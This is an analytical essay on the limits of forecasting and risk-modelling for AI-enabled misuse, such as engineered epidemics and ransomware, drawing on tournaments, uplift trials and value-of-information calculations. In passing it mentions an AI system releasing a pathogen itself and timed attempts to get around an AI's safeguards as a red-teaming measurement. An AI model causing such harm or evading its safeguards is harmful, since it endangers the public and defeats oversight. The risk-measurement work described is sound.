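A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from a reference class, which is a set of similar past events. Car insurers do this with accident records, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which records they use. Extinction caused by AI has no precedent. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

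A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of precedent. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they know enough about how the frequency of impacts varies with their energy to estimate how often much larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

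Without other grounds for an estimate, forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, and their judgements can differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, put it near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't be used to judge their estimates of rare events.

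They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion. If ε is the lowest probability that the cautious forecaster will give, the required numbers grow roughly as

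1/ε⁴ (logarithmic) and 1/ε⁶ (Brier)

A track record can sometimes reveal this kind of overestimation, although Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it can't. In their example the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough to detect the difference under the logarithmic rule. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Larger errors take fewer questions to detect. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three of them to happen, and if none does, the forecasts were probably too high. But for epidemic terrorism, nobody has 300 comparable events with known outcomes.

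Scoring rules can also push estimates up. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. It also rewards forecasters who are unsure of a probability for reporting the mean of their range, which can be far above the median.

Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these forecasts in public policy. They accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find them helpful. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, owes an explanation to the people made worse off. Narayanan and Kapoor think a number without a sound basis can't serve as that explanation.

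### Where misuse models have more to go on

The objection applies to some inputs of a misuse model much more than to others.

| Input | Main evidence | How far the objection applies |
|---|---|---|
| People with relevant degrees | Government statistics | Hardly at all |
| Losses from common cyberattacks | Incident reports and payment records | Partly, because the records are incomplete |
| Technical success with a given AI system | Laboratory trials and expert estimates | Less as researchers run more trials |
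| Serious attempts to start an epidemic | A few ambiguous plots | Almost fully |
| Deaths from a deliberate epidemic | Natural epidemics | Largely, because nobody chose those pathogens |

Multiplying a chain of factors also involves some deduction, but the arithmetic doesn't correct errors in the inputs. If the true intent rate is 30 times lower than the modeller thinks, the true risk is also 30 times lower than the estimate, however accurately the modeller counted graduates. Fitting a power law to terrorist attacks resembles the asteroid method, but there is no comparable physics to justify extending the curve.

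Misuse models still have a better basis than forecasts of losing control of AI. People have committed mass murder, tried to make biological weapons and extorted money from companies by hacking them. Researchers can repeat a laboratory trial with each new AI system. Modellers can also state what they assume about safeguards. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that forecasts of extinction lack a clear "no safeguards" case, because companies make AI controllable as part of making it useful. Righetti defines his case as unrestricted access to AI and no new defences, so others can at least estimate the same thing.

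In other respects, the objection is stronger for misuse. Researchers can test an AI system as often as they like but can't observe people secretly considering an attack. Good data on some inputs can also make the total look more reliable than it is. A reader who sees government statistics on doctorates at the start of a calculation may not notice that the intent rate a few lines later is largely a judgement.

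### A survey that has expired

In 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 security experts. Their median estimate of the chance of a major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths in the next ten years was 20%, and the mean was 32.6%. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of the attacks the survey asked about has happened since.

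Anyone who answered 100% was wrong, but the outcome is only weak evidence about the median, because a 20% risk leaves an 80% chance of no attack. The survey's means for the four types of attack, which were 29.2% for nuclear, 32.6% for biological, 30.5% for chemical and 40% for radiological, provide a slightly better test. If these were correct and the four risks were independent, the chance of a decade with no such attack was only 20%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the means were too high.

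Lugar had warned that his survey was not a scientific poll, and he and his staff chose the experts themselves. Booker and colleagues found that most documents citing the survey ignored the warning. One document, quoted by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024), gives 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, although the survey asked about an attack anywhere in the world.

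### Experts and superforecasters on engineered pathogens

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also covered biological risk. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports these medians from the final survey. A catastrophe here means that at least 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Outcome by 2100 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
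|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 0.85% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |

The groups nearly agreed about natural catastrophes, where history is some guide, but differed a hundredfold about extinction from an engineered pathogen, which has no precedent. We would expect this pattern if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. The difference would matter a great deal to a government because, with eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while 0.01% means 800,000.

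Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, and eight of the 14 who began the tournament were graduate students, so their medians may not represent the field. Their answers were also hard to reconcile. They gave a higher chance of catastrophe than the superforecasters, but their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. The superforecasters' medians were 0.038 such attacks by non-state groups and 0.15 by states. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with specific routes to harm, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself.

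Participants also disagreed about what to count as precedent. Some wanted to include attempted or suspected uses of biological weapons, but most counted only attacks that met the exact terms of the question. The stricter count gave a historical rate of zero for most of the questions on biological weapons.

### Too low on test scores, too high on practical help

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. Across four tests, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Participants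 overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, although taking the group's median improved accuracy substantially. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Accuracy on these questions had no significant correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so it can't settle whether 1% or 0.01% is the better estimate of extinction risk. The superforecasters' reputation can't settle this either, because they earned it mostly on short-term questions.

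Most participants in the 2025 survey on AI and biological risk expected AI to match the top team on the virology troubleshooting test years later than it did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI had probably also reached another ability in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

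Forecasts of the laboratory trial published in 2026 were wrong in the opposite direction. Before the results were available, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
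| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 12% forecast for the internet group was narrowly wrong. If that had been the true success rate, there would still have been about a 10% chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people. The 27% forecast for the AI group was clearly wrong, since it implied about 21 successes among 77 people and there were four. Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, but the samples were small and the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

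The forecasters changed their views of the danger only slightly after learning the results. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Before the forecasters learned the results, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

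So forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. A risk model that starts from test scores needs both estimates, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. But both errors came to light fairly quickly because people could observe the outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind but warn that exam scores are a poor guide to real-world effects, and the trial supports that warning.

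### Decisions imply numbers anyway

One reply to the critics is that a decision still depends on a risk even if nobody estimates it. The document that misreported Lugar's question also made this point, saying that weighing the costs and benefits of defence is meaningless without some likelihood of attack. It noted that most of the experts' answers ran from 10% to 50%, and that the top of that range would justify five times as much spending as the bottom.

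Suppose a safeguard on AI systems would cost society $1 billion a year. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per death, the safeguard is worth its cost if it prevents about 114 or more deaths a year. A regulator who accepts that value but rejects the safeguard as too expensive is assuming it would prevent fewer deaths than that, even without making an explicit estimate.

Working backwards like this also shows how accurate an estimate has to be. Righetti's reported figures imply that a safeguard that halved the added risk in his first AI scenario would prevent about 6,000 deaths a year, so his estimate could be 50 times too high and the safeguard would still be worth $1 billion. With the much lower intent rate in his appendix, it would still prevent about 260. If the safeguard cost $10 billion, it would have to prevent about 1,140 deaths to break even, and the decision would depend on which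 intent rate was right.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments chose policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. A $1 billion safeguard fails their test because the money is wasted if the risk is negligible, but going without it could lead to thousands of deaths a year if Righetti is right. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is a judgement about probabilities too, and it needs a basis as much as the forecasts they criticise. Their point about legitimacy still stands, because even if every decision implies a number, the people who have to pay may not find any particular number credible.

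Murray and colleagues also argue that publishing figures helps experts pinpoint where they disagree. To avoid spreading dangerous information, the tournament's organisers did not ask for the reasons behind estimates of catastrophe and extinction from pathogens, so nobody can tell whether the hundredfold gap comes from beliefs about intent, technical difficulty or how far a disease would spread. In SaferAI's ransomware study, by contrast, the experts could trace one dispute to whether new gangs would be accepted as affiliates.

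Identifying where people disagree doesn't resolve the disagreement, and few participants in the tournament changed their minds. The forecasters agreed more closely on biological risk after the laboratory trial, but this may not be due to the evidence alone, since they had also seen one another's answers.

### When an error cancels

Another common defence is that comparisons can be right even if the absolute figures are wrong. As the severity example in the previous section showed, an error that multiplies the risk by the same factor with and without AI doesn't affect the ratio between the two, but it does change the estimated number of deaths that AI adds.

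The error cancels only if it affects everything in the comparison equally. The table shows the yearly chance of an epidemic in Righetti's model under different intent rates, recalculated from his point values.

| True intent rates | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Righetti assumes | 0.16% | 1.14% | 7-fold |
| A tenth as high for everyone | 0.016% | 0.11% | 7-fold |
| A tenth as high for biologists only | 0.05% | 0.9% | 17-fold |
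| Ten times as high for biologists only | 1.2% | 3.3% | 2.7-fold |
| As assumed at baseline, but AI doesn't raise them | 0.16% | 0.69% | 4.2-fold |

A tenfold error that all three groups share cancels out of the ratio. An error that affects only the biologists changes the ratio a great deal, because AI increases their contribution much less than that of the other groups. Both tenfold changes for biologists are within Righetti's own interval. An error about how AI changes intent can't cancel either, because it affects only one side of the comparison.

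SaferAI's models contain an error that did not cancel. The simulated experts' ranges were narrower than the baseline ranges, and this mismatch helped make AI appear to reduce risk in two scenarios. Comparisons between types of attack are also easily distorted. An overestimated intent rate for epidemics makes biological attacks look worse relative to ransomware, because the ransomware model doesn't use that rate.

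### Which uses the evidence supports

These models are most useful for finding missing evidence. A modeller who can defend an actor count but not an intent rate learns that the intent rate needs better evidence, even if the total is badly wrong. Evaluators can also see which new tests would reduce uncertainty most. But reviewers can use a model to find gaps only in the steps its builder included, so they should also ask which steps are missing.

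The models can also help rank safeguards that reduce the same risk by different amounts. A measure that halves every attacker's chance of success prevents more deaths than one that cuts it by a fifth, whatever the intent rate. Rankings are less reliable when safeguards affect different people. In Righetti's first AI scenario, halving releases by non-biologists prevents 3.7 times as many as halving those by biologists. If the biologists' intent rate were ten times higher, halving their releases would prevent more. A modeller should check whether a ranking holds across the whole range of plausible inputs before anyone acts on it.

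Murray and colleagues hope that regulators will eventually set thresholds in terms of expected harm, but the evidence isn't yet good enough to set them that way. If a regulator allowed AI systems to raise the yearly chance of an epidemic to no more than 0.5%, it couldn't tell from Righetti's model whether a system that crossed his thresholds met the limit, because his interval for the first AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 12.75%. His interval without AI, from 0.02% to 1.4%, also includes 0.5%, so the risk might exceed the limit even without AI.

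A threshold based on a trial result is easier to apply, and a model can help regulators set it. With Righetti's baseline intent rate, each extra percentage point of technical success among STEM graduates adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. A regulator could use this figure to compare a threshold of five points with one of ten, but the conversion is only as reliable as the intent rate.

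A single headline probability has the least support. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions "at this time" because the methods are so new, and they offer their comparisons only as a proof of concept. People also interpret the same figure very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They consider that figure about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

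People can easily drop a number's conditions when they repeat it, as happened with Lugar's survey. Righetti's figure of about 1% a year applies only if AI has crossed his two thresholds and nobody has added safeguards or new defences. Anyone who quotes it should include those conditions and its interval.

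## Which parameters research can narrow

A study of an uncertain parameter is worth paying for only if its result could change a decision. Economists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from deciding after a study rather than before it. This value depends on how uncertain the parameter is, how much the study can reduce that uncertainty, and how much the parameter affects the outcome.

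In the earlier example, a safeguard costs $10 billion a year and halves the risk that AI adds in Righetti's first AI scenario. At his value per death, its yearly benefit is $52.5 billion with the intent rates in his model and $2.3 billion with the lower rate in his appendix. A regulator who thinks the two equally likely expects a benefit of $27.4 billion and adopts the safeguard. Learning the true rate would save an average of 0.5 × ($10 billion − $2.3 billion), or about $3.9 billion a year, because the regulator would drop the safeguard if the lower rate were right.

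Real studies can be wrong. If this study were right 80% of the time, a "low" result would leave a 20% chance of the higher rate and an expected benefit of $12.3 billion. The regulator would adopt the safeguard whatever the study found, so the study would be worth nothing. At 90% accuracy, a "low" result would reduce the expected benefit to $7.3 billion, and the study would be worth about $1.4 billion a year. If the safeguard cost only $1 billion, even a perfect study would be worth nothing, because the safeguard's benefit would exceed its cost at either rate.

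Parameters also differ in how much narrowing them would narrow the total estimate. In the biologists' part of Righetti's model, combining his ranges gives a 90% interval for yearly deaths that spans a factor of about 1,750. Knowing the chance of technical success exactly would reduce that factor only to about 1,200, whereas narrowing the intent rate from a hundredfold range to a tenfold one would reduce it to about 550. But the chance of technical success matters more for decisions about a particular AI system, because most of the risk the system adds comes from raising that chance, and companies already base their thresholds on capability.

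### How large a trial has to be

Randomised trials can measure technical success directly. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the trial's "power").

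| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 85 |
| 1% | 6% | 210 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.42% | 10,600 |
| 50% | 71% | 80 |

The first row, a rise from 1% to 11%, is the threshold in Righetti's AI scenarios. Under slightly stricter versions of the formula, detecting it takes nearly 90 people per group. His hypothetical trial has 100 participants in total, and with 50 in each group, it would detect that rise only a little more than half the time.

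The last two rows describe the same 1.42-fold relative improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. Researchers can detect it with a small trial if half the participants succeed without AI, but not if only one in 100 does. They can therefore learn more from intermediate steps that many people complete. The modeller then has to judge how far progress on those steps raises the chance of finishing the whole task.

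A trial can also show that two rates differ without measuring the lower one precisely. If 90 people take part and the true rate is 1%, researchers should expect about one success. One success gives a 90% interval from about 0.06% to 5%, which is wider than the 0.1% to 4% that Righetti already uses for STEM graduates. Ten successes would give an interval of about 6% to 18%, which lies entirely above the first.

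### Volunteers, attackers and newer models

Volunteers in a laboratory differ from attackers in ways that bias the result in both directions. Hong and colleagues let participants use the study's laptops only during study hours and blocked email and messaging, so nobody could ask a friend for help. An attacker has no such restrictions. But the volunteers had a working laboratory and no reason to fear arrest, and they were probably more persistent than attackers. About 84% of them attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions over eight weeks, whereas on Righetti's persistence curve, only half of the attackers who put in one month of effort are still trying after two.

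A modeller can partly correct for persistence by recording when each volunteer succeeds and giving less weight to late successes. Motivation is harder to correct for, because researchers can't recruit people who want to cause an epidemic. Trials may not be feasible for the most capable attackers. Murray and colleagues give the example of top state hacking units, whose espionage nobody could realistically reproduce in a trial with and without AI.

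Results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. At a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 experts, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one expert said that the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

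Computer-based trials are easier to repeat. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which covers the screen-based study Scale AI reported, describes two groups. Ten people without a science background did written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, and 47 people with programming experience typically did one longer task each. The many answers from the first group measure those ten people well, but ten people are a small sample of everyone who might attempt an attack.

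The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the US government set up a permanent programme to measure uplift through rapid, repeated tests, and that Congress pay for cheaper benchmarks and real-world studies. These are options for discussion, and the roundtable's participants did not necessarily endorse them. A permanent programme could have its laboratory, tasks and volunteers ready before a new model came out, which would remove much of the delay in testing it.

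Forecasters expect such trials to find modest effects for some time. After learning Hong and colleagues' results, the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents gave median forecasts of 7% success with AI for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. If the internet group stayed at 6.6%, detecting the 2030 difference would take about 650 people per group, and no feasible trial could detect the 2026 difference. A repeat could still put an upper limit on uplift.

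Even a dramatic result would leave most of the uncertainty about the overall risk. The same respondents' median estimate of the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of participants succeeded at the core tasks and 1.3% if 50% did. The second estimate is about four times the first, whereas the middle half of their original estimates spanned a 200-fold range.

### Auditing the obstacles

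Researchers can also test some real-world obstacles. With the authorities' permission, auditors can send test orders to companies that make synthetic genetic material and count how many the companies stop. About 100 independent tests would measure that share to within ten percentage points, though attackers may do better than the average by looking for the company with the weakest checks. Screening is only one factor in operational success, so an audit can't show how many attackers the police would catch or how many would fail through their own mistakes.

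Outsiders often can't see the results of such work, since a published list of weaknesses would help attackers. This secrecy has already affected expert estimates. In a survey that Righetti used, the median expert thought that only about 10% of science graduates could obtain restricted genetic material, even without mandatory screening. A large group of experts gave far higher figures, and some of them cited private tests. The Federation of American Scientists describes a compromise of publishing general findings and sharing sensitive details through protected channels. A risk model would need only the overall pass rate and its uncertainty interval.

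Murray and colleagues suggest adding another factor that testers could measure, the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the relevant AI. A developer can pay people to try to get around its safeguards and record how many succeed and how long they take. As with uplift trials, the result would apply only to the system and safeguards tested.

### What governments may know about intent

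Righetti expects the intent rate to be harder to narrow than the other parameters, but thinks government agencies with private information may have more options. A few reliable cases would help a great deal. If attempts occur independently at a steady rate, the 90% interval for that rate depends on how many the record contains:

| Attempts in a complete record | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
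| 1 | 90-fold |
| 2 | 18-fold |
| 10 | 3-fold |

An agency that knew of ten serious attempts could therefore replace Righetti's hundredfold range with a threefold one. In practice the gain would be smaller, because no agency sees every abandoned plot and officials would disagree about which cases were serious. Agencies could still publish a count and their definition of an attempt without identifying anyone.

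Measuring how much AI changes intent would take much longer. Righetti's first AI scenario doubles the number of attempts worldwide, from about 2.6 a year to 5.2. Detecting that change by the same standards as in the trial calculation would take about nine years of complete records before it and nine after.

### Severity and the limits of waiting

Epidemic models can help estimate severity by simulating how far a disease would spread under different public health responses. Righetti also suggests estimating severity separately for different types of attacker, which would test his assumption that biologists and amateurs cause equally deadly epidemics. But some uncertainty about whether a release would spread may have to remain, because a study that established which pathogens could cause an epidemic would also give attackers that information.

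The chance of an extreme death toll is even harder to estimate. If epidemics follow a power law that starts at 10,000 deaths, with an α of 0.5, only one in 100 would kill more than 100 million people, so researchers would need records of about 1,000 epidemics to expect ten that large. They could instead estimate α from smaller epidemics. With 100 on record, sampling error alone would leave α between about 0.4 and 0.6, and the chance of exceeding 100 million deaths between 0.4% and 2.5%. Even that sixfold range assumes that the power law still holds for epidemics larger than almost any on record.

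Waiting to see whether attacks happen is no substitute for research. The number of years without an event needed to exclude a yearly hazard h at 95% confidence is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h)

which is roughly 3/h. Excluding a hazard of 1% takes 298 quiet years, and conditions would have to stay the same throughout. Excluding 12.75%, the top of Righetti's interval for the first AI scenario, would take 22 years, which is still far longer than any generation of AI systems lasts. Attempts are a better thing to count, because in that scenario they would be hundreds of times as common as epidemics.

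### Yearly feedback from cybercrime

Researchers can use outcomes to refine models of common cyberattacks much faster. SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms implies about 38 ransom payments a year. If investigators could count them all, one year's count would give the underlying rate to within about a third. A tripling of the rate would be obvious within a year, and even a 50% rise would be close to statistically significant.

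A count of payments can correct the product of the factors, but it can't show which factor is wrong. If the model predicts 38 payments and investigators count 80, there could be more gangs, more attempts per gang or a higher success rate than the model assumed. Threat intelligence, the information that security firms and governments gather about attackers, can help estimate the number of gangs. Security companies' records of blocked attacks can help estimate attempts and success rates, and insurance claims can help estimate the loss per attack. All three sources matter because Murray and colleagues found that no single factor could explain the spread in total risk, and that all four contributed similarly to the uncertainty.

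The data have serious gaps, even apart from attackers' unreported failures. Murray and colleagues note that victims may stay silent to protect their reputations and can't report attacks they never detected. Criminals also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to both steal and encrypt victims' files, but increasingly it only steals them. Figures more than a year old may be out of date, so modellers have to keep updating their models and sometimes replace them.

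Yearly losses change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as police operations or better backups, so incident data can correct a model's estimate of total harm more reliably than its estimate of uplift. Incident reports that recorded failed attacks and any evidence of AI use would help separate AI's effect from these other causes, although investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

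### The parameters compared

The biological ranges below are Righetti's 90% intervals, and the cyber ranges come from SaferAI's ransomware scenario. The last column is a rough judgement based on the calculations above.

| Parameter | Present range | Possible study | Likely narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM graduates with the means | 10 million to 40 million | Better data on degrees and wealth outside the US | Slight, because the range is already narrow |
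| Their technical success without AI | 0.1% to 4% | Trials with many hundreds of people | To about fivefold with 500 people in the control group |
| Their technical success with AI | 11% assumed | Repeated trials with new models | To about threefold if 10 in 90 succeed, but only for the models tested |
| Operational success of non-biologists | 10% to 70% | Authorised audits of screening and detection | Large for screening, moderate for the whole stage |
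| Intent rate of STEM graduates | 0.003 to 0.3 per million per year | Review of government case files | Slight from public data, possibly large from private records |
| Effect of AI on intent | Doubling assumed | Long-term count of serious attempts | Very little for many years |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | Outbreak models and response exercises | Slight, because some of the research would be dangerous |
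| Deaths per epidemic | 100,000 to 10 million | Epidemic models for different attackers and responses | Moderate for typical epidemics, very little for the extreme tail |
| Access to unrestricted AI | Full access assumed | Timed attempts to get around safeguards | Large for one system, until the system or its safeguards change |
| Ransomware gangs | 1 to 40 | Shared threat intelligence | Large, with yearly updates |
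| Attempts per gang per year | 75 to 500 | Records of blocked and failed attacks | Moderate, because definitions of an attempt vary |
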